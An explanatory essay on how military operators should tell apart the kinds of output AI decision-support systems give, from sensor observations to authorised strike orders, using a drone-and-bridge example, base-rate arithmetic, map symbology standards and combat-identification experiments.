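# What an AI output asks of a military operator: telling observation, information, analysis, prediction, recommendation, proposed action and authorised action apart

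## Seven kinds of output, and how a military decision becomes an order

Armed forces use software to help people decide whom to watch, what to attack and with which weapon. Such a program, called a decision-support system, informs or advises a human decision but does not carry it out. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel's report for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes these systems as tools that display, combine or analyse relevant information, or that propose ways of reaching a goal. Simple ones calculate, for example, how far an aircraft can fly on its remaining fuel. Systems that learn from examples can also label objects in a video feed, and their developers want them to forecast what those objects will do and suggest a response. The operator, meaning the service member who receives the output and must judge it, pass it on or act on it,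 may see all these kinds of output on one screen in the same typeface. They need different checks, and some leave the operator much less to decide than others.

### A vehicle at a bridge

Suppose a drone is circling above a river, and at 14:02 its thermal camera records a vehicle at a bridge. Software that receives the picture could show the operator any of the following.

| Kind of output | What appears on the screen | Question it answers |
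|---|---|---|
| Observation | "Heat source at this position, 14:02" | What did the sensor register? |
| Information | "Object six metres long, east end of bridge, stationary 14:02 to 14:06; thermal camera, drone 3" | Where was it, when, and what is the source? |
| Analysis | "Enemy armoured vehicle, 80 per cent" | What is it, or what is it for? |
| Prediction | "Will cross the bridge by 14:25" | What will happen, or what would happen if somebody did something? |
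| Recommendation | "Best option: artillery strike before it crosses" | Which option is best, given the objective? |
| Proposed action | "Battery B, two rounds, this grid reference, 14:12. Approve?" | Should exactly this happen? |
| Authorised action | "Strike ordered by the commander, valid until 14:20" | Who may do what, and until when? |

An observation is what a sensor or source registered, before anyone interprets it. Here it is a bright patch at one place in the picture and a reading from the camera's clock. It can be wrong if the instrument is at fault, for example if a pixel is faulty or the clock runs slow. A sheet of roofing warmed by the sun would not make it wrong, because the roofing is a heat source too. The operator can check the observation against the raw picture or a second sensor, and the crew that runs the camera is responsible for it.

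Information consists of observations that a person or a program has processed and given a time, a place and a source, without judging what they mean. In the example, software has joined four minutes of pictures, measured the patch and placed it on a map. Each of those steps can fail. A wrong altitude for the drone can put the object on the wrong bank, and the software can merge two objects that pass close together into one. The result can be checked against the pictures and landmarks on the map, and the staff who run the processing are responsible for it. The table uses "object" in this row because "vehicle" would already be a small judgement. A track, which is a system's running record of one detected object, mixes information with analysis because it holds an assigned identity as well as the object's position and movement.

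Analysis is a judgement of what the information means, such as an identity or a purpose. *JP 3-60* (2018), the US joint doctrine on targeting, distinguishes two kinds of identification. Positive identification comes from observing and analysing an object's characteristics, for instance by sight, by its electronic emissions or through a friend-or-foe system. Combat identification is a characterisation accurate enough to support a decision to engage. The accuracy it requires therefore depends on the decision, and an identification good enough for keeping the camera on the vehicle may fall well short of what a strike requires.

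The ICRC explains that a learning system may identify an object by how closely it matches the labelled examples in its training data, so the 80 per cent may be a measure of that match. A civilian lorry with the right outline could score well, and so could an enemy vehicle that friendly troops have captured. A useful check needs a different kind of source, such as a patrol that can see the bridge. The analyst who passes on the identification is responsible for it. Even if the identification is correct, the ICRC holds that no technical indicator can replace the judgement of whether somebody may lawfully attack the vehicle.

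A prediction is a claim about what will happen, or what would happen if somebody did something. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human interactions, which lack accurate models and directly observed data. A shell's flight time can be predicted from physical laws, but whether the driver crosses the bridge depends on his orders and his nerve. CSET counts questions such as "What will the enemy do?" among those whose uncertainty nobody can fully remove. At 14:06 the operator has nothing at the bridge to compare the forecast with, and can only ask how often such forecasts have come true and what this one is based on. If artillery destroys the vehicle at 14:12, nobody will learn whether it would have crossed. The people who built and tested the model are responsible for its record, while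 the officer who presents the forecast to a commander is responsible for using it in this case.

Targeting has long used conditional predictions. *JP 3-60* describes models that compute a weapon's expected effect from the target's size, shape and hardness and the altitude and angle of delivery. Staff also estimate the civilian harm a strike would cause. Where such harm is possible, the doctrine forbids deciding whether to strike solely through a "mechanistic or numeric process" or solely on the casualty estimate.

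A recommendation is a claim that one option is better than the others for a given objective. It can be wrong even when every row above it in the table is right. The software may have ranked the options by how surely they destroy the vehicle while the commander wants the bridge intact, or the list of options may have left out waiting. The operator can check this by asking what the objective was and which options were ranked lower. *JP 3-60* has targeting staff supply several weapon solutions for a target, in order of effectiveness, with an estimate of collateral damage for each type of weapon. The commander can then weigh collateral damage against effectiveness, which a single "best option" does not allow. Whoever makes the recommendation is responsible for the advice, and the commander is responsible for accepting it.

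A proposed action is fully specified and awaits only a decision. The recommendation was to use artillery some time before the vehicle crosses. The proposal specifies the battery, the number of rounds, the place and the minute. If one of these details is out of date, for example because the vehicle moved forty metres at 14:09, the proposal is wrong, even though the recommendation may still be good. The staff who prepared the proposal are responsible for the details. The person who approves it must check them against the newest information and is responsible for the approval.

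An authorised action is one that someone with the authority to do so has ordered or permitted, within stated limits. It is valid or invalid, rather than true or false as an identification is. It is invalid if the person who gave the order had no right to give it, if the time is past 14:20, or if the vehicle in the sights is a different one. The camera can help only with the last of these. For the others, the operator has to check who gave the order, to whom and with what limits. The commander is responsible for the action, though not alone, since the ICRC holds that the legal duties in an attack fall on the people who plan it, decide on it and carry it out.

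No single standard defines all seven kinds of output, so these are working definitions drawn from targeting doctrine and from research on how people use automation. Military manuals are likely to use the words differently. Allies do not share a definition of "target", for example. NATO's joint targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, includes any area, structure, object or person against which a force can use a capability to create an effect, and it counts changes in people's attitudes as effects. The United States entered a reservation because its own definition covers only an entity or object that performs a function for the threat. Terminology is not uniform within a single ministry either. The preface to one edition of the US Department of Defense dictionary reports over 2,500 doctrinal terms and a separate repository of more than 25,000 policy terms, which need not meet the dictionary's criteria.

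Real outputs also combine several kinds. The ICRC contrasts a plain description, in which software classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, with the sort of output it expects from newer systems. In its example, the system predicts with 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy battle tank and a threat, then advises that long-range artillery is the best course. The ICRC uses "prediction" here as machine-learning engineers do, for any answer a model gives. Under the working definitions, the vehicle's identity is analysis, "threat" is partly analysis and partly a forecast of what the crew will do, and the advice to use artillery is a recommendation. Because the 85 per cent figure comes first, a hurried reader could apply it to the whole output, but it covers at most the identity and the threat. The output gives no probability that artillery is the best course, and it is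 hard to see what such a number would mean without a stated objective.

### What the four-stage model covers

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out the best-known scheme for sorting automated functions. It names four classes of function that designers can automate: information acquisition, information analysis, decision selection and action implementation. At the bridge, acquisition is pointing the camera and recording the heat. Analysis is working out that the patch is an armoured vehicle. Decision selection is choosing among a strike, a longer wait and a closer look, and implementation is aiming and firing. Each function can be automated to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic, so a drone might steer its own camera while a person makes all the choices. The paper argues that automation changes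 what people do as well as reducing their work, and the model was meant to help designers decide what to automate and how far.

Military researchers also adopted the model. *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, by Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, uses it to design support for operators who supervise several uninhabited vehicles and occasionally take over by hand. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which reports experiments with a decision aid for avoiding collisions at sea, uses a coarser version of the same division. It classes an aid that only diagnoses the present state as less automated than one that also advises what to do about it. Most earlier research on what leads people to depend on such aids had studied only those that diagnose, so its findings may not apply to those that advise.

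Most of the seven kinds fit into the four stages. Observation belongs to acquisition. Information spans acquisition and analysis, since somebody or something has to process the raw readings. Analysis belongs to the stage of the same name, recommendations and proposed actions come out of decision selection, and implementation is the carrying out of an authorised action.

The model has no stage for prediction. "The vehicle will cross by 14:25" looks like an extension of analysis. "A strike now would bring down the east span" looks like part of choosing, because choosing involves comparing what different options would do. Treating the first as analysis and the second as choosing is harmless for many purposes, but it hides the fact that a second camera can immediately test an identification but not either forecast.

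The four stages leave out authority altogether, because they describe functions, and a function is the same whoever has the right to perform it. The line "Battery B, two rounds, this grid reference, 14:12" is a proposed action before the commander gives the order and an authorised action afterwards, although the text and the amount of work the software did are unchanged. The model was meant for designers of automation in general, including cockpits and control rooms, so the omission is not a fault. But a designer could assign every function of a weapon system to the correct stage and still not know who may order it to fire.

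### From finding a target to ordering a strike

Military doctrine describes this. The US armed forces, like NATO, handle targets that come up during an operation in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The 2018 edition of *JP 3-60* lists the tasks for each step, and the bridge example goes through them as follows.

*Find* means detecting an object and doing a first sorting. The staff may decide that it is a potential target that needs handling now, or one that can go into the slower planning process. If they decide it is not a target, they discard it or enter it on the no-strike list. If they cannot tell, the doctrine has them keep looking. *Fix* means focusing sensors on the object, locating and identifying it, and working out how much time there is. *Track* means keeping it in view and updating that time. In the *target* step, the staff develop options, match a weapon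 to the object, check the restrictions, assess the risk, select a method and, as the last listed task, "decide". *Engage* begins with ordering the engagement and transmitting the order, and the strike follows. *Assess* covers the results and may end in a new recommendation to the same people to attack again.

The steps can overlap and repeat, but the lists separate deciding from ordering. Somebody chooses a method, and then somebody gives an order and sends it to the people who will fire. AI outputs can inform every step up to the decision. The order is a different type of act because its force comes from who gives it.

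Engagement authority is the right, held by a named person or post, to order the use of a weapon against a target. Who holds it depends on whether the strike was planned in advance. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, planners normally prepare strikes 72 to 96 hours ahead and put them into an air tasking order, which usually covers 24 hours. The joint force commander approves the planned missions, and the commander of the air component then passes engagement authority to the operators who fly them. Those operators must follow the rules of engagement (a command's orders on when and how its forces may use force) and the other instructions that come with the tasking order. For targets that nobody planned for that day, the joint force commander designates who has which authority, and may divide it among the components of the force by location, capability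 or type of target.

If the bridge is on today's tasking order but the vehicle on it is unexpected, the crew overhead may have authority to engage the bridge but not the vehicle, even though their screen can show both with the same marker. Some decisions are made outside the theatre. Under *JP 3-60*, a target goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President when the expected collateral damage exceeds set criteria. A paper on authorities from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff describes a shared understanding of who holds which authority, up and down the chain and across partners, as key to command. "Strike authorised", with no name or limits attached, is therefore not yet enough for an operator to act on.

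### Decision support and autonomous weapons

*Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) distinguishes decision-support systems from autonomous weapons by the role each leaves to people. A decision-support system does not issue the order, and it is designed so that a person can accept, revise or reject its output. Once someone has activated an autonomous weapon, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it needs no order for the particular target.

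The difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon lies in what the output is connected to, not in the algorithm. Holland Michel notes that the tools that support human decisions today, including target-recognition software, could do the same work inside an autonomous weapon. "Enemy armoured vehicle, 80 per cent" can be a caption for an analyst or the trigger for a missile, and it may be impossible to tell which from the output alone.

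The formal power to reject an output is also weaker than it sounds. Amoroso and colleagues argue that decision support raises problems of human control even though people keep the final say by design. One problem arises when a single program identifies the vehicle, forecasts its movement, picks the weapon and writes the fire order. Judgements that several people used to make separately then reach the operator as one item, and Holland Michel warns that the human role can shrink to approving or rejecting the plan. The operator then decides whether to trust the system rather than whether this vehicle, at this bridge, is a tank.

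Automation bias, which means relying on an automated output more than its accuracy warrants, makes the problem worse. Amoroso and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a tendency to defer to a system's recommendations despite warning signals or retrievable information to the contrary. Their definition describes the most damaging failure, because evidence against the output was available. The broader definition also covers operators who had no contrary evidence and never looked for any. How often either happens, and under what conditions, is an empirical question.

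The kinds of output also differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. If the screen shows an observation, an analysis, a forecast or a piece of advice, her inaction won't cause the battery to fire, though it can still lead to harm if the vehicle is about to open fire on the far bank. If the screen shows a proposed action, the effect depends on how engineers have set up the software, since some systems wait for approval and others go ahead unless a person stops them in time. If it shows an authorised action, other people may already be carrying it out, and her inaction lets them continue.

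The effect of pressing "accept" depends on the kind of output. If she accepts the identity, she commits herself to a view of what the vehicle is, but everything else stays open, including whether anyone may lawfully attack it. If she accepts the recommendation, she agrees with advice, and somebody still has to decide what to do. If she accepts the proposed action, she settles the identity, the forecast, the objective and the choice of weapon all at once, whether or not any person has looked at them. If she accepts the authorised action, the commander has already decided to strike, and she is left with smaller but real questions: whether the order covers her, whether it is past 14:20, whether that is still the same vehicle, and whether a bus has driven onto the bridge since 14:06.

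## Observation, information, analysis and prediction: what the system claims about the world

The caption "Enemy armoured vehicle, 80 per cent" is the result of a chain of processing steps and contains several judgements that nobody in the room has made. Designs differ, but most systems that identify objects from sensor data work roughly as follows.

### From a warm patch to an enemy vehicle

The chain starts with the observation, which is the sensor return. For every pixel, the thermal camera records a number that depends on how much infrared radiation reached it.

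A detector, typically a neural network, then computes a score for each part of the picture, usually between 0 and 1. The score reflects how closely that part matches the detector's training examples. Here measurement turns into judgement, because the score depends on which pictures the developers collected and how people labelled them. A network trained on summer footage may give the same vehicle a lower score in snow.

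Somebody also has to set the threshold score a patch must reach before the software draws a box round it. With a threshold of 0.6, a patch scoring 0.61 appears on the screen and a patch scoring 0.59 does not. Setting the threshold is a judgement about the consequences of errors. A lower one finds more vehicles but raises more false alarms, which may be fine for pointing a camera and quite wrong for aiming a gun. The screen usually shows neither the threshold nor the patches that fell below it, so an operator looking at an empty road cannot tell whether the detector found nothing or gave a patch a score of 0.59.

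The class label comes from a fixed list. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues describe software that classifies an object provided the object exists in its digital library. A vehicle missing from the library may get no label, or the label of the listed class it most resembles. Even for a listed vehicle, the scores can be close. If "armoured vehicle" scores 0.48 and "tractor" scores 0.44, an operator whose screen shows only the top label can't see that "tractor" scored nearly as high.

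Fusion combines the camera's result with other sources, such as a radio intercept or a second drone. Suppose two sources each favour "armoured vehicle" over "lorry" by four to one, and nothing else favours either. If the sources err independently, together they favour "armoured vehicle" by sixteen to one, and its probability rises from 80 per cent to 94 per cent. If the second drone runs the same detector on the same outline, its agreement adds almost nothing, and the probability should stay near 80 per cent. The operator can't tell from the fused number alone whether the sources were independent.

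A single fused number can also hide a disagreement. Couch and Miller (2025), in *Ethical Human-AI Agent Interface Considerations*, propose a cockpit display that would keep it visible. Their scheme, called subjective logic, divides the evidence on an aircraft's identity into belief, disbelief and ignorance, which add up to one. For a sensor in thick fog, ignorance is close to one. An ordinary probability would be 50 per cent, the same as for a clear view of something ambiguous.

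Couch and Miller cite Audun Jøsang's consensus operator as one rule for fusing such opinions. It weights each sensor's belief by the other sensor's ignorance, so the combined belief is (b₁u₂ + b₂u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂), where b is belief and u is ignorance. Suppose that, on whether the vehicle is hostile, the camera has belief 0.7, disbelief 0.1 and ignorance 0.2, and a radio receiver has 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The rule gives belief 0.52, disbelief 0.34 and ignorance 0.14. The combined ignorance is lower than either sensor's, although the sensors contradict each other. In the example they draw, the overall belief is "enemy" while one sensor leans towards "neutral", and the pilot can see this and decide which sensors to rely on or whether to look again. So far this is a design, with no results from pilots who have used it.

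Tracking joins the detections over time. The software estimates where the object should be in the next picture and attaches the best-matching detection to the same record, which is also a judgement. If two vehicles pass close together under trees, the software can swap them and attach the identity an analyst gave one vehicle to the other. If the camera loses the object, many trackers keep moving its symbol for a while at the last speed and heading, so the operator sees a smoothly moving vehicle that the camera is no longer observing.

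Finally, a person or a software rule gives the track an identity, and its symbol on the map changes to match. This step caused problems long before neural networks were used. *Analytic Procedures for Designing and Evaluating Decision Aids* (Miller, Morris and colleagues, 1980) examines air defence on US warships that shared their tracks through a set of linked computers called the Naval Tactical Data System. Enlisted trackers, who usually learned the job in a few days, watched radar screens and placed a computer symbol over each blip. Identification operators then changed the symbol to show what they thought the object was. Both often worked from incomplete or conflicting signals, but the system gave them no way to record how sure they were, and nobody could check the raw data later. The ships did not send each other the raw radar picture either, so a guess appeared on the next ship's console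 as a symbol with no sign of uncertainty. According to Miller and colleagues, wrong interpretations spread fast, and the source of an error was often hard to find.

They concluded that the most fundamental improvement would be for the system to accept, process and display uncertainty. They argued that the crews were already dealing with uncertainty in their heads, and that the officers who assigned weapons had to guess how reliable a track was from much less evidence than the tracker had seen. This was their answer to the obvious objection that the crews already had more information than they could handle. I find no measured error rate supporting these claims.

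The evidence is interviews with naval personnel and the researchers' own rankings, so it supports the mechanism better than it supports any estimate of how often the mechanism caused harm.

### One alert in five

Even a detector that works exactly as its makers claim can be wrong most of the times it raises an alert. Suppose it examines 10,000 objects, of which 50 are missile launchers, and raises an alert for 95 per cent of the launchers and 2 per cent of everything else. It would raise about 48 correct alerts and 199 false ones.

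| | Launchers | Other objects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 47.5 | 199 | 246.5 |
| No alert | 2.5 | 9,751 | 9,753.5 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

About 47 alerts are true and 199 are false, so the chance that a given alert is a launcher is 47.5 / 246.5, or 19 per cent. The 95 per cent is the share of launchers that set off an alert, whereas the operator needs the share of alerts that are launchers. The two can differ widely when launchers are rare, because even a 2 per cent false-alarm rate produces many false alerts when there are very many lorries.

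Expressing the same calculation as odds shows how much the alert contributes. Before the alert, the odds that an object is a launcher are 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. An alert is 47.5 times as likely for a launcher as for anything else (0.95 / 0.02), so it raises the odds to 47.5 to 199. That is strong evidence, and the detector is well worth having because it reduces 10,000 objects to fewer than 250 while missing only two or three launchers. An operator can use the output to decide where to look next, but it is not nearly reliable enough for deciding what to hit.

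The developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to about 0.05 per cent to make nine in ten alerts correct. It is often easier to check the alerts with a second sensor. If a different sensor with the same error rates examines only the 246 alerts, about 45 launchers and 4 other objects remain, so 92 per cent of the remaining alerts are correct. This works only if the two sensors make different mistakes. A decoy with the right shape and a warm engine might fool both. The same arithmetic applies when software scores people, as journalists have reported it doing in Gaza.

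A score of 0.95 is the result of a calculation whose last step squeezes the answer into the range from 0 to 1. It is not a 95 per cent detection rate or a 95 per cent chance that the object is a launcher. A tester has to count to find out whether 95 of every hundred objects with that score are launchers. Suppose a tester does this on a test set in which half the objects are launchers, and finds that the scores are exactly right. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1. Since the starting odds were even, the evidence in the picture multiplies the odds by 19. In the field the starting odds are 1 to 199, so the same picture with the same score gives odds of 19 to 199, which is a chance of about 9 per cent, even though nothing has gone wrong with the software. An operator who sees "0.95" therefore needs to know where the testers checked the score and how common launchers were there.

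### Two conventions that keep the kinds apart

Military map symbols have separated some of these judgements for decades. The American standard is MIL-STD-2525, and NATO's APP-6 uses a closely related scheme. In 2024 a standards catalogue still listed MIL-STD-2525E, the Department of Defense's *Joint Military Symbology* (2022), as the current edition. Esri's *Creating military features from standard messages*, which documents how its mapping software handles the symbols, lists the letters that older editions assign to each identity. The right-hand column gives their usual meaning.

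| Letter | Identity | State of the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| P | Pending | Nobody has evaluated the object yet |
| U | Unknown | Somebody has evaluated it and could not identify it |
| A | Assumed friend | Probably friendly, judging by its features, behaviour or origin |
| F | Friend | Identified as friendly |
| N | Neutral | Identified as belonging to neither side |
| S | Suspect | Possibly hostile, judging by its features, behaviour or origin |
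| H | Hostile | Identified as enemy |

"Pending" and "unknown" both mean that nobody can yet say what the object is, but a pending object still needs somebody to look at it, whereas somebody has already looked at an unknown one. A second look at an unknown object with the same camera may waste time. Software that marks everything below its threshold "unknown" removes this distinction. The letter also doesn't show who made the judgement, when or on what evidence, so those details have to go in text beside the symbol.

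The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-2525B w/CHANGE 2* has a separate code for time, with one status for present positions and another for positions that are "anticipated, planned, suspected, or on order". Mapmakers draw a solid outline for the first and a dashed one for the second. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-2525C*, the 2008 edition, kept the wording. The distinction is useful, but the second status combines things that an operator has to check in different ways. An anticipated position is a prediction, a planned one is somebody's intention, a suspected one is an uncertain analysis of where something is now, and "on order" describes a move that waits for a command. The operator can see from a dashed outline that the object may not be there, but she has to ask why.

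In the same edition, the Department of Defense replaced the term "affiliation" with "standard identity". The newer term fits the codes better because observers assign an identity such as "suspect" to a vehicle and may withdraw it, whereas an affiliation belongs to the vehicle.

ODNI's *ICD 203*, a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence that took its present form in January 2015, sets standards for intelligence analysts. One standard, as ODNI's *Objectivity* summarises it, is to distinguish underlying intelligence information from the analysts' own assumptions and judgements. At the bridge, the information is that an object six metres long stood at the east end from 14:02 to 14:06, and the judgement is that it is an enemy armoured vehicle. That judgement depends on the assumption, which may never appear on the screen, that no friendly vehicles are on this side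 of the river. If a friendly patrol crossed at 13:50, the judgement is no longer supported, but the information is still sound. A language model's summary can combine all three in one fluent sentence, leaving the reader unable to tell which part to give up.

The directive also separates the likelihood of an event from confidence in the basis for the judgement. The standard vocabulary attaches ranges to likelihood words, so that "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent. According to ODNI, confidence may depend on the quantity and quality of the sources, the logic that connects them and the analysts' understanding of the topic. Suppose two analysts both put the chance that the vehicle is hostile at 60 per cent, but one has three independent sources that partly conflict and the other has a single blurred picture. A clear photograph should change the second analyst's estimate much more than the first's.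 A commander can't see this difference from the 60 per cent figure alone, which is a good reason to state confidence separately. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence.

A display that reads "80 per cent confidence" merges the two. It might mean that the vehicle is hostile in 80 per cent of such cases, that the picture was fairly sharp, or only that a network's last layer produced 0.8. ODNI also asks analysts to name the causes of uncertainty and, where appropriate, the indicators that would change it. "Probably hostile; based on outline only; a view of the markings would settle it" does this in about a dozen words. The directive governs written products, which have room for a sentence like that, but the designer of a map caption has to decide whether to make room for one.

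### When the reply is "unknown"

An "unknown" result is dangerous when a soldier is deciding whether to shoot. Some armies have tried devices that help a soldier identify another soldier in the rifle's sights. A unit on the gun sends a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. In *Combat Identification (15au)*, the closing report of a Canadian defence research project, Bryant (2009) points out that the main weakness of such a device is that it can recognise only friends whose transponders work. If no reply comes, the person may be hostile, neutral, or a friend with a broken transponder.

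How strongly a missing reply suggests an enemy depends on how many friends, enemies and civilians are in the area. Suppose a patrol meets 50 friendly and 50 enemy soldiers, and one friendly transponder in five has failed. "Unknown" then comes up for all 50 enemies and 10 friends, so 83 per cent of the unknowns are enemies. If the patrol instead meets 90 friends and 10 enemies, "unknown" comes up for 18 friends and 10 enemies, so most of the unknowns are friends. A soldier who treated every "unknown" as an enemy would usually be right in the first operation, but would shoot more friends than enemies in the second. Civilians carry no transponder, so any in the area would add to the unknowns.

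For the Canadian project, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied how people use such an aid, and published the work in 2009. Earlier studies had no clear measure of reliance, so the team built one from signal detection theory, which describes a person's choices by sensitivity, or how well she tells enemies from friends, and response bias, or how ready she is to shoot when in doubt. Both are calculated from the hit rate (the share of enemies she shoots) and the false-alarm rate (the share of friends she shoots). The theory also gives the best possible bias once the experimenter has set the share of enemies and the reward or penalty for each outcome.

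In the patrol example, the reply "unknown" is five times as likely for an enemy as for a friend, so a soldier who receives it should accept visual evidence one-fifth as strong as she would otherwise demand before shooting. If she becomes more willing to shoot than that, she is relying on the aid too much. The extreme case is reading "unknown" as "enemy". If the reply doesn't change her willingness to shoot, she is relying on it too little. This measure is better than asking people whether they trust a device, because it gives a correct answer to compare them with.

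Participants struggled to estimate how reliable the aid was. Those who believed it was reliable tended to trust it, and those who trusted it tended to rely on it, but belief and reliance were only weakly related. Bryant concludes that trust was poorly matched to the aid's true accuracy, so a person might over-rely on a bad aid or ignore a good one. When the experimenters told participants the true reliability, both trust and reliance became appropriate. This is encouraging, since telling people a number is easy. But somebody has to know that number, and in a real operation the failure rate of transponders and the share of civilians can change within a day.

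A second experiment varied how the aid was activated and the form of its feedback. Those changes affected trust but generally did not affect reliance, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for watching what people do. A third experiment tested ways of displaying reliability. Participants told friend from foe better when a graphic faded as reliability fell, and relied on the aid more appropriately when one display combined identity and reliability.

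The same project tested how soldiers' own expectations affect their decisions. Twenty-eight Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village in four blocks of twelve encounters, and before some blocks they read that there was a general threat in the area. After that warning they reported more hostile contacts, but they were no better at detecting real enemies and marked slightly more friends and neutrals as hostile. An expectation of danger works like a base rate, and the briefing had raised it. In another experiment, participants shot more friends when friends might have a conspicuous feature that normally marked the enemy. When the uncertainty was about the enemy's features instead, they missed more enemies but shot no more friends.

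These findings all come from the laboratory. The project planned a field trial but dropped it because organisers of military exercises would not rearrange them for an experiment. One study, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, did use live fire. Twelve military police soldiers shot at friendly and threat targets using a rifle-mounted identification aid that was 100 or 60 per cent reliable, while wearing goggles that let through different amounts of light. Visibility and the aid's reliability both had significant effects, but the size of each effect is uncertain because only twelve people took part.

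Labels on a screen do not always sway people, however. In 2024 Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to act as a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away. Each trainee watched twelve video clips of a person producing either a weapon or a harmless object, with a correct label, an incorrect label or none. The trainee clicked the mouse to shoot or let the clip run out. The 54 trainees who saw clear footage decided correctly in 77.6 per cent of clips, and another 27 who saw darkened, blurred footage did so in 69.4 per cent. The label had no statistically significant effect in any of the four analyses, while the object in the person's hands had a significant effect in three.

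This is good evidence against a large effect of labels when people can see for themselves, but weaker evidence about smaller effects or about people who can't see for themselves. In one series of blurred clips, the model's estimated chance of a correct decision about a uniformed person with a rifle was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label. That 17-point gap was not significant, so the experiment could have missed effects that a commander would care about. The cadets also saw the video itself, whereas an operator who receives only a symbol on a map has to rely on the label.

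The paper's figures may be an example of the confusion behind the launcher problem. It reports that, in the clear clips, the cadets were right 96.1 per cent of the time when they should have held fire and 68.9 per cent when they should have shot, and it infers that they hesitated to shoot. But in its model, about 94 per cent of decisions are correct for a uniformed person with a rifle and about 32 per cent when the object is a camera. The figures fit together much better if 68.9 per cent is the share of shots that were justified, rather than the share of armed people whom the cadets shot. On that reading, the cadets were too quick to fire, at least at people holding an oddly shaped camera.

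### Predictions about tracks, intentions and plans

Military software also produces predictions, which a patrol cannot go and check. There are at least three kinds, and they go wrong in different ways.

A projected track extends an object's movement into the future. The simplest version adds speed multiplied by time to the last known position. If the vehicle is driving at 10 metres per second, give or take one, the projection is accurate to within about 60 metres after one minute and 600 metres after ten, as long as the driver holds his course. But he may change course, and if the camera loses him for three minutes, he could be anywhere within 1.8 kilometres at that speed, on any road. Miller and colleagues sketched a display for this case, which replaces a lost track with a region where the undetected aircraft is likely to be. A region is harder to aim at than a point, but it shows more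 accurately what is known about the aircraft's position.

Inferred intent is harder to test. In the naval system, assessing a threat meant estimating an aircraft's mission and its chance of success, and no sensor can detect a mission. Software can learn that vehicles which stop at a bridge for four minutes often cross it, but "preparing to attack" is a label an analyst gave to past cases, so the software learns to reproduce the analyst's judgement, including any mistakes. The evidence usually fits several intentions. A driver who stops at a bridge may be scouting, waiting for orders or mending a tyre. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down.

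A forecast of a plan's outcome is conditional, such as whether the vehicle would still cross if engineers blocked the road. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* says policymakers need assumptions about both the likelihood of events and their potential consequences, and commanders need both too. But a record of what happened can be a poor guide to what would happen if somebody intervened. Suppose there are 200 past cases, 100 convoys and 100 lone vehicles, and blocking the road halves the chance of a crossing for each type.

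| | Road blocked | Road open |
|---|---|---|
| Convoys | 36 of 90 crossed (40%) | 8 of 10 crossed (80%) |
| Lone vehicles | 1 of 10 crossed (10%) | 18 of 90 crossed (20%) |
| All cases | 37 of 100 crossed (37%) | 26 of 100 crossed (26%) |

Software trained only on the bottom row would find more crossings where the road was blocked, and might advise leaving it open. But commanders had blocked the road mainly against convoys, which were determined to cross anyway. The raw record may be good enough to answer "will it cross?" when nobody plans to interfere. To answer "would it cross if we blocked the road?", the software must compare cases that were similar apart from the roadblock. It can do this only if the records include whatever led commanders to act, which they often don't. The physical effect of a shell on a bridge is easier to establish, because engineers can deliberately repeat the test.

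### Keeping score

Forecasts can be good or bad even though each one concerns a single event. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she calls 80 per cent likely happen 80 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Testers check this by grouping forecasts by their stated probability and comparing that probability with how often the events happened.

The usual overall measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. If a system gives each of ten vehicles an 80 per cent chance of crossing and eight cross, its score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10, or 0.16. If only five cross, the score is 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have received for giving every vehicle a 50 per cent chance.

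A program can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. In the launcher example, a program that gave every object a 0.5 per cent chance of being a launcher would be both, with a Brier score of about 0.0050. A program that put "95 per cent" on every alert and zero on everything else would score 0.018, more than three times worse, even though it had found nearly all the launchers. If it put the correct 19 per cent on its alerts instead, its score would fall to about 0.0041, the best of the three, although only the displayed number had changed and the detector was the same. A low Brier score therefore means little until somebody compares it with the score from stating the base rate for every object.

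Testers also need many cases. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who says "80 per cent" ten times will see six or fewer of those events happen about one time in eight, so a short record can make a good system look bad or a bad one look good. Testing is harder in war, because once a force strikes a vehicle, nobody can check the forecast of what it would have done. The record then covers mainly the forecasts that nobody acted on, and has no results for the cases where the force relied on the software most. Testers can fill some of the gap with exercises, or by running the software for a period and keeping its forecasts hidden until afterwards.

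### A forecast drawn as a fact

Suppose the software predicts that the vehicle will be on the far bank at 14:25 and draws it there with the same solid red symbol it uses for vehicles seen on camera. The operator who asked for the projection knows that the symbol is a forecast. An officer who opens the map at another headquarters sees an enemy vehicle across the river and starts to plan around it. If another program takes its input from the map, the forecast comes back as information, with a position and a time, and may even seem to confirm the original forecast.

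The dashed outline for anticipated positions distinguishes predictions from sightings, but only if every program that handles the data preserves the status code. If software passes on position and identity but drops the status, the prediction appears as a sighting, though nobody decided that it should. The dashes also don't show how likely the crossing is, or whether the forecast assumes that friendly forces will stay out of the way, so the symbol needs a number and a few words beside it.

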